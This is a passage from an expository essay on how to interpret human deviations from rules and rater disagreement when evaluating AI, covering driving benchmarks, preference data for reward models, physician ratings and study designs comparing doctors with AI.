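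Benchmark designers can also write exceptions into the rule. Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* documents a version of the score for Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. This version suspends the lane-keeping check while the car is signalling, for a second before and after signalling, and while the car is crawling in a queue. These exceptions depend on what the car is doing, so they apply whether or not the human broke the rule. A car that left its indicator on would therefore never fail the lane-keeping check. The exceptions also cover only the reasons for breaking the rule that the designers thought of, which may be why Autoware's version also keeps the human-reference filter.

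The most reliable option is to have people look at the scene, as Cao and colleagues did with the hidden traffic light. A reviewer who finds a wrong label can correct it, which fixes the score for every path. If there was an obstacle, the reviewer can mark its position and the part of the road a car could reasonably use to get round it. If the driver just drifted, the penalty stands. Some scenes will remain unclear, and the evaluator can report both scores for those.

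At a minute each, reviewing all 12,576 training scenes would take about 210 hours. The official leaderboard's test set would take far less time. It includes 450 recorded scenes, and about 55 of them would need review if humans failed a check as often as in the training data. Its other 5,462 scenes are computer-generated views from positions the human never drove through, so they contain no human deviations to review.

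## Sorting disagreement among people who rate AI answers

NAVSIM can at least check whether a simulated car left the road, but when people judge a chatbot's answers, often the only evidence about which is better is what other people chose.

Developers collect large numbers of judgments from raters, who read a question and two AI answers and pick the better one. A second AI, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters also grade finished chatbots, sometimes with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a good answer should meet.

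The rule here can be the majority's choice, the rubric, or the verdict of an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to grade answers. A rater who chooses differently deviates from the rule. Developers often keep only the majority's choice for training, which treats every dissenting rater as wrong.

### Why a rater might dissent

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot whether coffee is good for you. Suppose one answer praises coffee's antioxidants and the other warns about blood pressure. Four raters prefer the first answer, and a fifth prefers the second.

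The fifth rater may have clicked without reading, or may value caution more than the others do. The rater may be a cardiologist who spotted a false claim in the first answer, or may have pictured someone with high blood pressure asking the question while the other four pictured someone healthy.

The cardiologist knows a fact that the other raters lack, but the rater who pictured a patient has no extra information. Only the person who asked knows their own blood pressure, and this rater made a different assumption about it from the other four. The two cases are easy to confuse because something outside the record shaped both choices.

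An evaluator who suspects that a dissenter knows something the others don't can check the claim or ask more experts. If the question is missing a fact, more experts will only add more guesses, so the evaluator has to supply the fact and ask everyone again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) similarly argues that retraining raters can help when they have ignored the instructions, but that the instructions need to change when the raters' answers depend on unstated assumptions.

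Scores alone do not show why raters disagreed. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of AI answers in Arabic, examined the 50 answers on which raters disagreed most, each of which had received both the lowest score, 1, and the highest, 5. One answer, to a request to write about the harms of the hijab, scored 5, 5 and 1 because the raters differed over how to judge a refusal. Another, to a question about when a daughter may live with her boyfriend, scored 1, 1 and 5, which the researchers attributed to a rater's error.

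Sometimes the AI grader has information that the human lacks. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes two cases in which a human grader reported that a transcript contained no final answer, while an AI grader marked the answer correct. In both cases, the researchers had accidentally cut off the human's copy at about 4,000 characters, before the answer appeared.

### When the question leaves something out

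HealthBench is a large test of AI answers to health questions. Doctors read a conversation and an AI's reply and say whether the reply meets one criterion from a rubric. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 doctors and found that the doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

For 8,526 of the cases, a separate panel of physicians had already noted whether the question left the right response uncertain, and why:

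| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Missing context or unclear wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This may be because doctors who know the evidence is mixed can still agree on whether an answer conveys this. But if a patient asks about a dose without giving an age, one doctor may picture a child and another an adult.

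Yet these categories explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. Doctors still agreed in 72% of the cases with missing context or unclear wording, so the category is a poor guide to any single case. The 3% figure could understate the practical effect. The rates in the table work out to about 1,640 disagreements. If clearer questions had lowered the 28.0% disagreement rate to the level of the other two groups, there would have been about 500 fewer disagreements, or three in ten. This assumes that the unclear questions were otherwise no more contentious than the rest.

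Differences in how strict the doctors were mattered little. The doctor's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in whether an answer passed, the criterion for 15.8%, and the particular case for the other 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that doctors disagreed more or less when judging cases in their own specialty. A difference there might have pointed to expert knowledge, but the test was weak because they had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had judged.

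The data cannot show who was right in a disagreement. In 94.1% of cases only two doctors gave a judgment, so when they disagreed there was no majority. No doctor judged the same case twice, so the 81.8% mixes doctors' considered views with judgments they might have reversed a week later. Those reversible judgments could be a large share. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

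### Filling the gap for everyone

Malaviya and colleagues tested how raters judge answers when they are given context that the question leaves out. They took 3,580 questions from five collections that developers use to test chatbots, and three AI models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context. For each of these 1,881, the models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Raters then compared answers from pairs of chatbots with or without this context.

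Agreement here means the average share of raters who chose the most popular option, so a two-to-one split counts as 67%. Context raised agreement by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. Every increase was statistically significant for AI judges, but for human raters, with 100 questions per pair of chatbots, only the increase from 66% to 75% was significant.

Context could also reverse which chatbot came out ahead. These are the win rates for two models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ties making up the rest:

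| | Human raters: GPT-4o – Gemini | AI judges: GPT-4o – Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 40% – 49% | 39% – 53% |
| Context for raters only | 41% – 51% | 54% – 46% |
| Context for raters and chatbots | 53% – 33% | 68% – 32% |

In the first two rows, the raters compared the same answers. The AI judges reversed their ranking once they had the context, but the humans did not. Human rankings flipped only in the last row, where the chatbots had written new answers with the context in view, so that reversal may reflect how well each chatbot uses context more than how raters fill gaps. The human samples are also small. The first-row figures correspond to 33 wins against 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

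Human raters who were given the context also got a checklist. They marked whether each answer met each stated requirement before giving an overall preference, and this step may account for some of the increase in agreement. The experiment shows that raters agree more when they all picture the same asker, but because the context was invented, it doesn't show what the real asker needed.

Raters can also agree because they all lack the same information. In *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024), crowd workers judged replies in 40 conversations about films. Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation rated more replies as relevant than those who saw all of it, apparently because they had no grounds for objecting. Those without context agreed with each other moderately well, so an evaluator who looked only at agreement could have missed their shared bias.

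Showing raters the full conversation raised their agreement about relevance from 0.53 to 0.70 but lowered their agreement about whether a reply was useful from 0.64 to 0.56. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These raters could also see the user's next message, and that message together with the full conversation may have given them more conflicting signs to weigh.

### What raters disagree about

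Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two large datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each with four raters, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each with three to five. Leaving out cases where the raters had at most slight preferences, they disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these and assigned one or more causes to each:

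| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
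| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual leanings, not from their errors. The table gives good reason to doubt that dissent is mostly carelessness, but it doesn't measure how much of it is. The last row covers the AI's mistakes, which one rater may notice and another miss, and no row covers inattentive raters. The researchers also inferred the causes from the questions and answers. Because two answers usually differ in length, a disagreement could be attributed to length even when a rater clicked at random. It would help to compare these figures with how often the same features appear in pairs where raters agreed.

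The last row may also include raters who knew something the others didn't. If only one of four raters can tell that a piece of code will fail, a majority vote discards the best-informed judgment. An evaluator could look for these cases by running the code.

The outputs of reward models and AI judges tend not to show where human raters disagree. In MultiPref, an AI judge chose one answer over the other in 74% of the pairs where people disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed.

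Two raters who find both answers acceptable may also disagree only because each has to pick one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let 20 Malaysians accept or reject each of three answers separately. For 85 of 107 questions, at least two of the three raters per question accepted two or more of the same answers. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

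That result is weaker evidence of a shared view than it looks. Raters accepted 65% of all answers. If each rater had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would have had two or more answers with majority support, almost exactly the share Chua and colleagues observed. The study does show that people often accept several answers when the form allows it.

### Asking raters to explain and recheck

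Showing raters their own work again is a more direct way to separate mistakes from real differences. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI*, using a simpler task than rating chatbots. Four raters read pairs of statements and said whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each.

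At least a month later, the same raters saw all the labels and reasons for every item, without names, and said whether each reason made sense. If a rater rejected their own earlier reason, the researchers treated it as a mistake.

In one item, the first statement was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction but later rejected that reason, presumably because a low minimum price does not rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three raters still accepted the reason, so a majority vote among those three would have kept the mistake.

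Raters stood by 88.6% of their reasons, but found at least one mistake of their own in 188 of the 500 items. Removing these mistakes raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect, and lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. If each item has one label that everyone can accept, about a third of the other labels were mistakes by the raters' own account.

Those proportions will not carry over to other tasks, because the researchers picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed, and the four raters were the first author and master's students in computational linguistics. The method can also miss errors, since a rater who misunderstands the instructions will probably approve the same mistake a month later. It can also lose sound judgments if a rater withdraws one after giving in to a colleague's better-written reason.

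Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these data using two definitions of error. The odds of error were nine times as high on ambiguous items when error meant departing from the consensus, but about a third lower when it meant rejecting one's own earlier reason. So dissent was more common on ambiguous items but less likely to be a slip. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the raters' own answers to identify ambiguous items.

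Chew and colleagues also suggest checking which raters accept each other's reasons. If a few items confuse everyone, the task probably has one right answer that is sometimes hard to find. If the same raters keep accepting each other's reasons and rejecting everyone else's, they are probably reading the task differently from the others.

Raters can also sort their disagreements themselves. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, raters marked each disagreement as an error, a difference of interpretation, or two answers that could both be correct. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Once they corrected the errors and counted answers that could both be correct as matching, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were differences of interpretation.

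A cheaper method is to have raters highlight the words behind their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) used data in which people had labelled posts as hateful or merely offensive. The highlighted words overlapped about as much between raters who chose different labels (0.59 on average) as between raters who chose the same label (0.57). This suggests that raters who disagreed noticed the same things but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. The evidence isn't conclusive, because even a careless reader can find the insult in a short post.

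When the rule is a written definition, some deviations are clearly errors. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations in which most human raters disagreed with most AI judges about whether the user's intent fell into a harmful category. Raters often chose one category, such as financial harm, and left out non-violent crime, although the instructions allowed both. These raters may have fully understood the conversation and still mislabeled it.

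Few preference datasets collect any of this. HelpSteer3, which *RightDiff* (2026) uses to train an AI judge, is an exception. Its professional raters write a reason for each preference, so a rater who knows something others don't can at least say what it is.

### What averaging does to hidden context

Most developers don't sort disagreements at all. They pool the choices and let the reward model find scores that fit them. The usual model, known as Bradley–Terry, assumes that every answer has a single quality score u, and that the chance of a rater preferring a to b is:

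e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%. The model treats a dissenting choice as random noise and assumes that an answer's quality is the same for everyone.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyzed what happens when that assumption is false. They define hidden context as any information that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. This includes raters' values, their expertise, the instructions they received, their guesses about who is asking, and even momentary slips.

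They proved that the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers a, b, c from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. This table shows how often each answer beats the others:

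| | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

Dividing each total by two gives the average chance of winning, which leaves the order unchanged. The reward model puts b first, although 60% of raters prefer a to b. This might be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks b last and 40% rank a last. But the result depends on c being included. If the developer had collected only comparisons between a and b, a would have won.

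Raters who understood this could also exploit it. If the 60% pretended to prefer c to b, b's total would fall to 0.8 and a would come first with 1.2. A recorded choice might therefore be strategic rather than a mistake or an honest preference, though few raters know enough about the others to attempt this.

The comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the nuisance of reading this information, and 20% gain 20 units. Including it benefits users by an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues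 proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long raters take, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. But raters who click without reading are also fast, so a quick choice doesn't always indicate a strong preference.

Averaging works for some kinds of hidden context. If the context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, independently, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average benefit. Ordinary carelessness may come close to this, but expert knowledge does not, because it affects ratings of particular answers. Suppose 10% of raters are pharmacists who recognise that one answer recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, while everyone else prefers that answer for its friendly tone.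 The answer wins 90% of its comparisons, and collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not change that.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the reward model should learn a distribution of scores for each answer. In the simpler of their two versions, each answer has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the chance of a rater preferring a to b is:

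Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a's average is one point higher than b's. If both spreads are 0.5, raters prefer a 92% of the time. If a's spread is 2 instead, they prefer it 69% of the time. Fitting the model to many comparisons can distinguish a wide spread from a small gap between averages, because an answer with a wide spread sometimes beats excellent answers and sometimes loses to poor ones.

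They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The reward model's input did not include which question the rater had received, so the question was hidden context. The visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but 53% for the mixture. The drop showed that the text lacked information that affected the ratings, even though the model had no labels identifying that information.

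The spread also helps guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The resulting answers tend to look good to raters who care about helpfulness and bad to those who care about harm. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts. A model that learned a distribution, and judged each answer by the low end of its range, preferred it for 13%, but was slightly less accurate on ordinary helpfulness questions (66% compared with 68%).

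The method has done less well on natural disagreements. Zhang and colleagues in effect gave reward models one strongly contested pair of answers and one other pair, and measured how often each model identified the contested one. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method did so 55% of the time in MultiPref and 57% in HelpSteer2, where guessing would give 50%. Zhang and colleagues' own versions, which also used ties and the strength of each preference, reached 62% and 65% at best. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing.

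Even a perfect estimate of the spread would not explain it, since careless clicking and conflicting values can look the same. Consider three groups of raters:

- Half rank the answers a, b, c, and the other half c, b, a.
- Half rank them a, c, b, and the other half b, c, a.
- Everyone chooses at random.

In all three groups, every answer beats every other exactly half the time, so we cannot use the pooled choices to distinguish two opposed camps from raters choosing at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons between two answers cannot, in general, identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. In this example, full rankings would be enough to distinguish the opposed camps from the random raters.

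### Ratings without a settled preference

When we explain disagreement among raters by carelessness, values, knowledge or guesses about the asker, we assume that an attentive rater has a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had never considered, and changed their answers when the wording changed.

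They sort ratings into four kinds. Some have no opinion behind them, and some reflect preferences that people construct on the spot, for example from whatever the wording brings to mind. Others come from faults in the measurement, such as a confused rater, and the rest express genuine preferences. They think only genuine preferences are a sound basis for training a chatbot to serve people with different values. A personal reward model built for someone with no settled view would be fitted to noise.

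In PRISM, one of the two datasets Ghafouri and colleagues used, some people scored the same exchange more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello". The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases had no opinion behind them, 14 reflected opinions constructed on the spot, 4 were measurement faults, and 1 reflected a genuine but unsettled view.

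These proportions describe only ratings that were already known to be inconsistent, so they do not mean that 57% of all ratings are empty. Among 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgment of what a person could reasonably have an opinion about. The rater who scored the greeting may have been comparing it with the exchange just before it.

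In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people scored how harmful various prompts were. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a very similar request worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three pairs of prompts equivalent, and 16.7% of the scores for those pairs differed by more than 30 points. With so few pairs, the exact figure may depend heavily on their wording.

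The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This shows that inconsistency does not always average out across raters, but it does not show that the new verdicts are better. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 for harm has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for such raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

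They also report that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. This makes inattention a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, although a rater can pass a check and lose concentration later.

The argument is most convincing for greetings and for value questions that a rater has never thought about. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. An unstable rating can also be somewhat informative. Someone who prefers a to b three times out of four has a weak preference, and a reward model can reasonably learn from it.

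Repeating a case can show that a rater's view is unstable, but raters with stable views may still understand the task differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass every consistency check and still disagree. The evaluator would have to ask them what they think the word means.

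## Designing a comparison in which deviations can be read

An evaluator who has not yet collected the data can avoid many of these doubts, often by asking the human for a little more information at the time of the decision.

### Recording forecasts and reasons

The easiest step is to have the human write down a reason and a forecast with every decision, before anyone knows the outcome. The human can't invent the reason afterwards, and the forecast helps separate what the human believed from what they wanted.

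Suppose a rule keeps patients in hospital if their risk of serious illness is above 20%. It puts two patients at 10%, but their doctors keep both. One doctor also writes down 10%, while the other writes 50%. A doctor who weighs only the two possible mistakes should keep a patient with risk p when:

p / (1 − p) > (harm of an unnecessary stay) / (harm of a missed illness)

At the rule's cut-off of 20%, the odds are 1 to 4, so the rule treats a missed illness as four times as bad as an unnecessary stay. The doctor who wrote 10% must think a missed illness is more than nine times as bad. That doctor agrees with the rule about the patient's risk but disagrees about how bad each error is, which patient outcomes cannot settle. The doctor who wrote 50% disagrees with the rule about the risk. If only 12 of 100 patients with such forecasts fell ill, and the hospital stay did not prevent the illness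 in the others, this doctor overestimated the risk.

When the decision can change the outcome, the human should give a forecast for each of the two choices, although the evaluator will be able to check only one. The form should appear in every case, because if it appears only after a deviation, doctors can save time by following the rule.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected forecasts from 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists used a slider to show how likely each condition was, and separately said whether they would treat the patient or follow up. Some had a chance to win a $120 bonus that increased with the accuracy of their forecasts, but the bonus made no significant difference to the results. Forecasts avoid the bad incentives of contests based on choices. Babichenko notes that tests comparing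 experts' forecasts typically encourage honest reporting.

### Hiding each side's answer from the other

A human who sees the AI's answer first may copy it, which reduces the number of deviations and makes agreement hard to interpret. When Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's predictions, the average gap between the radiologists' forecasts and the AI's shrank by 18.3%.

At the virtual clinic studied by Zeltzer and colleagues, doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, and nobody recorded whether they did. The log therefore looks the same whether a doctor read the advice and rejected it, probably for a reason, or never saw it and may have overlooked something the AI had noticed.

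One solution is to have the human commit to a provisional answer, then see the AI's answer, then decide. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared this procedure with showing the X-ray and the AI's answer together, in an experiment that 19 radiologists completed. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which humans answered first. In one of them, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of bowel lesions.

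The human gives a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer and a final one afterwards. The provisional answer can be compared with the AI's without the AI having influenced it, and the final answer shows which deviations the human still defends. A deviation that disappears may have been a slip, or the human may have given in to the AI. This procedure takes longer, and people may put less effort into the first answer if they know help is coming.

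The AI's inputs also must not reveal the human's answer. If they include the tests a doctor ordered, for example, the AI can infer what the doctor suspected.

### Asking the same person twice

If a doctor would have decided differently on another day, the deviation was probably not based on anything the doctor reliably notices. Borgohain and Mariathas call this variation "occasion noise."

Suppose a doctor deviates from the rule in 100 of 1,000 cases and reads all 1,000 again a month later. If 60 of the deviations rest on something the doctor always notices, and the other 40 fall at random among the remaining 940 cases at each reading, about 62 will recur. If all 100 were random, only about 10 would. But a doctor can repeat a mistake, so a deviation that recurs may still be wrong.

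Agarwal and colleagues used three designs, two of which included repeat readings:

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Readings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patient repeated | 159 | 60 | 60 |
| Every patient read under all four combinations of history and AI | 33 | 60 | 240 |
| Every patient read without the AI, then with it | 35 | 50 | 100 |

In the second design, at least two weeks passed before a radiologist saw the same patient again. The radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, which suggests that they had forgotten it. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) points out that comparing the two readings in the third design mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of seeing the case again. Agarwal and colleagues used the other two designs to check for effects of practice,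 and found that practice made radiologists faster but not more accurate.

Repeat readings are expensive. The researchers paid the radiologists' companies a piece rate of $7.50 to $13.00. If that was the price of one reading, the 13,040 readings in the first and third designs cost roughly $98,000 to $170,000. The 33 radiologists in the second design worked for a Vietnamese hospital group and received no payment for the study.

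The method also needs something that the human can look at again, such as an X-ray that a radiologist can reread. An emergency doctor can't repeat a first meeting with a patient, though a video would preserve some of what the doctor saw.

### Leaving some choices to chance

When the decision affects the outcome, the evaluator can ask the human for a choice and then assign the action by lottery. This can provide evidence that is missing from a log of records, actions and outcomes. Schechtman and colleagues proved that such a log can never show that college advisers chose the students who would benefit most from their help.

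Suppose a rule would call none of 4,000 students with similar records, but advisers want to call 2,000 of them. A lottery then selects half of those 2,000 students, and half of the others, for a call. These are the shares who return the next term:

| | Called | Not called | Effect of a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser wanted to call | 85% | 70% | +15 points |
| Adviser did not want to call | 88% | 87% | +1 point |

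Without the lottery, the advisers would have called everyone they wanted to. In the log, 85% of the called students would have returned, compared with 87% of the others, so the calls would have looked slightly harmful. The lottery shows that the calls helped and that the advisers picked the students who needed them. Because the students' records were similar, the advisers must have known something that the rule did not use.

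A lottery needs many cases, because with 100 students in each cell instead of 1,000, chance could plausibly explain the difference between 15 points and 1 point.

Random assignment is also ethical only where both choices are acceptable. Advisers rarely have time to call everyone, so a lottery may be as fair as any other way of choosing whom to call. But if a doctor is convinced that a patient will die at home, nobody should decide at random whether to send the patient home. The evaluator has to exclude such cases, even though hidden information may matter most in them.

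### Giving both sides the same information

In a matched-information design, the evaluator randomly assigns doctors to two groups. One group sees only the record that the AI normally uses, and the other has full access, which here means the doctors' notes and a video of the patient as well. The evaluator also runs the AI twice on these patients, with and without the notes and video. Suppose the results are:

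| | Record only | Full access | Gain from the added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| AI | 76% | 83% | 7 points |
| AI's lead | 6 points | 3 points | |

An ordinary comparison would include only two of these numbers. It would compare doctors doing their normal work, at 80%, with an AI that reads the record, at 76%. A reader might conclude that doctors have better judgement, but the AI is more accurate whenever both have the same information. The doctors' lead of 4 points comes from what they could see:

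80 − 76 = (83 − 76) + (80 − 83) = 7 − 3

The added information raises the AI's accuracy by 7 points, and the doctors score 3 points lower than the AI when both have it. The evaluator could also start with the doctors, who gain 10 points from the information and score 6 points lower than the AI when neither has it. Both calculations give a 4-point difference, but they divide it differently between information and skill because the doctors gain more from the information than the AI does. It is better to report all four accuracies than to pick one division.

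The doctors' lead still matters in practice, because they will make more correct decisions than the AI if the hospital can't give it the notes and video. Comparing 80% with 76% doesn't show that the AI would make more correct decisions than the doctors if it had them. Testing both sides on the record alone can cause the opposite mistake, because a hospital might see the AI's lead of 76% to 70% and replace doctors who get 80% right in their normal work.

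The design can also help explain individual deviations. If 1 in 10 doctors departs from the rule for a patient when they see only the record, but 8 in 10 do with full access, the added information is very probably the reason. If half of each group departs from it, the doctors are probably interpreting the record differently. The evaluator still needs an outcome, or a good substitute, to tell who was right.

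An evaluator would need about 290 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doctors' 10-point gain. Detecting the 3-point gap between doctors and AI at full access would take about 2,600 in each group, though fewer if both judged the same patients. Some information is also hard to record. A doctor who meets the patient may notice something the camera misses, and the AI cannot receive it.

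### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Agarwal and colleagues came close to this design. They always showed radiologists the chest X-ray and randomly varied whether they also showed them the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results, can change what an X-ray means. For example, a cloudy patch may be fluid, pus or blood, and if the patient has no persistent cough, pneumonia becomes less likely and cancer more likely.

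The 324 patients came from Stanford's hospital system. Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital set the standard by giving their own probabilities, and a condition counted as present if these averaged more than 50%. Agarwal and colleagues explain that many chest conditions have no definitive test. Where tests exist, doctors order them selectively, which creates the selective labels problem. Expert opinions are available for every patient but can be wrong.

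The history moved the radiologists' forecasts 4.0% closer to the standard. The average distance was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the change was only about 0.01. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

Radiologists could also add information to the AI's predictions. Among X-rays to which the AI gave similar probabilities, radiologists working without the AI gave higher probabilities to patients who had the condition than to those who did not. This could reflect the patient's history or a better reading of the image. Because the researchers randomized whether radiologists saw the history, they could show that it contributed separately.

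The researchers ran the AI only on X-rays, never with the history. Such text is hard to collect on a large scale because privacy law requires someone to review it by hand. Without a test of the AI with the history, the small benefit to radiologists could mean either that the history contained little useful information or that the radiologists used it badly. A large gain for an AI given the same history would have pointed to the second explanation.

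The standard may also have favoured people with the history, because the five experts had it too. The researchers acknowledge that this made the comparison harder for the AI. They got similar results with several other standards, including one based on the other participants' answers.

Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI's predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but hurt their performance when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its predictions came from the same X-ray. An evaluator who tests radiologists only with AI help could therefore underestimate what they know. The researchers concluded that most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

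### A visit that reveals more than the questionnaire

At the virtual clinic, the AI used health records and a five-minute questionnaire of about 25 questions. The doctor had the same information and the video visit. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' decisions as optimal in 67.1%. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions to be potentially harmful.

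Here the AI scored higher with less information, so information does not explain its lead. The lead may reflect skill, but the scoring may also have favored the AI. A decision had to follow guidelines to be rated optimal, and the AI's developers had built guideline-based rules into it. This is partly agreement scoring, although the reviewers could make allowances for circumstances such as a patient's travel plans.

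Zeltzer and colleagues listed why one side scored better in 111 disagreements between the AI and the doctor where reviewers found at least one side inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI did better in 71, most often because the doctor had left out a test or referral, treated without enough evidence or departed from a guideline.

The doctor did better in 40 cases. In about 7 of these, the patient's story had changed or was inconsistent, and in about 5 the AI's diagnosis did not match what the doctor saw on video. These 12 are good candidates for hidden information. In about 9 more, the AI had wrongly sent the patient to an emergency department. Zeltzer told The Jerusalem Post that when a COVID-19 patient reports shortness of breath, a doctor might find only mild congestion. Some of the 9 may have involved hidden information of this kind, and in others the doctor may have judged the same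 facts better. Hidden information therefore explains perhaps 12 to 21 of the 40.

The evaluator could narrow this range by using the visit transcripts to correct the questionnaire answers and then rerunning the AI. Other doctors could decide the same cases from the questionnaire and health records alone. Together, these steps would complete a matched-information design without new patients.

The results also leave out 133 visits in which the AI withheld its advice because it was unsure whether the patient needed emergency care. Doctors may have had the most to add in those visits.

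### Questioning the same simulated patient

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, gave doctors and an AI system called MAI-DxO the same simulated patients. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, puts the AI's accuracy on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* at about 83%, compared with about 36% for doctors who could consult reference materials. On a separate set of emergency cases, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives 80% for the AI and 47% for doctors.

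In the *SDBench* simulation by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, each side starts with a short summary and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the correct one and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

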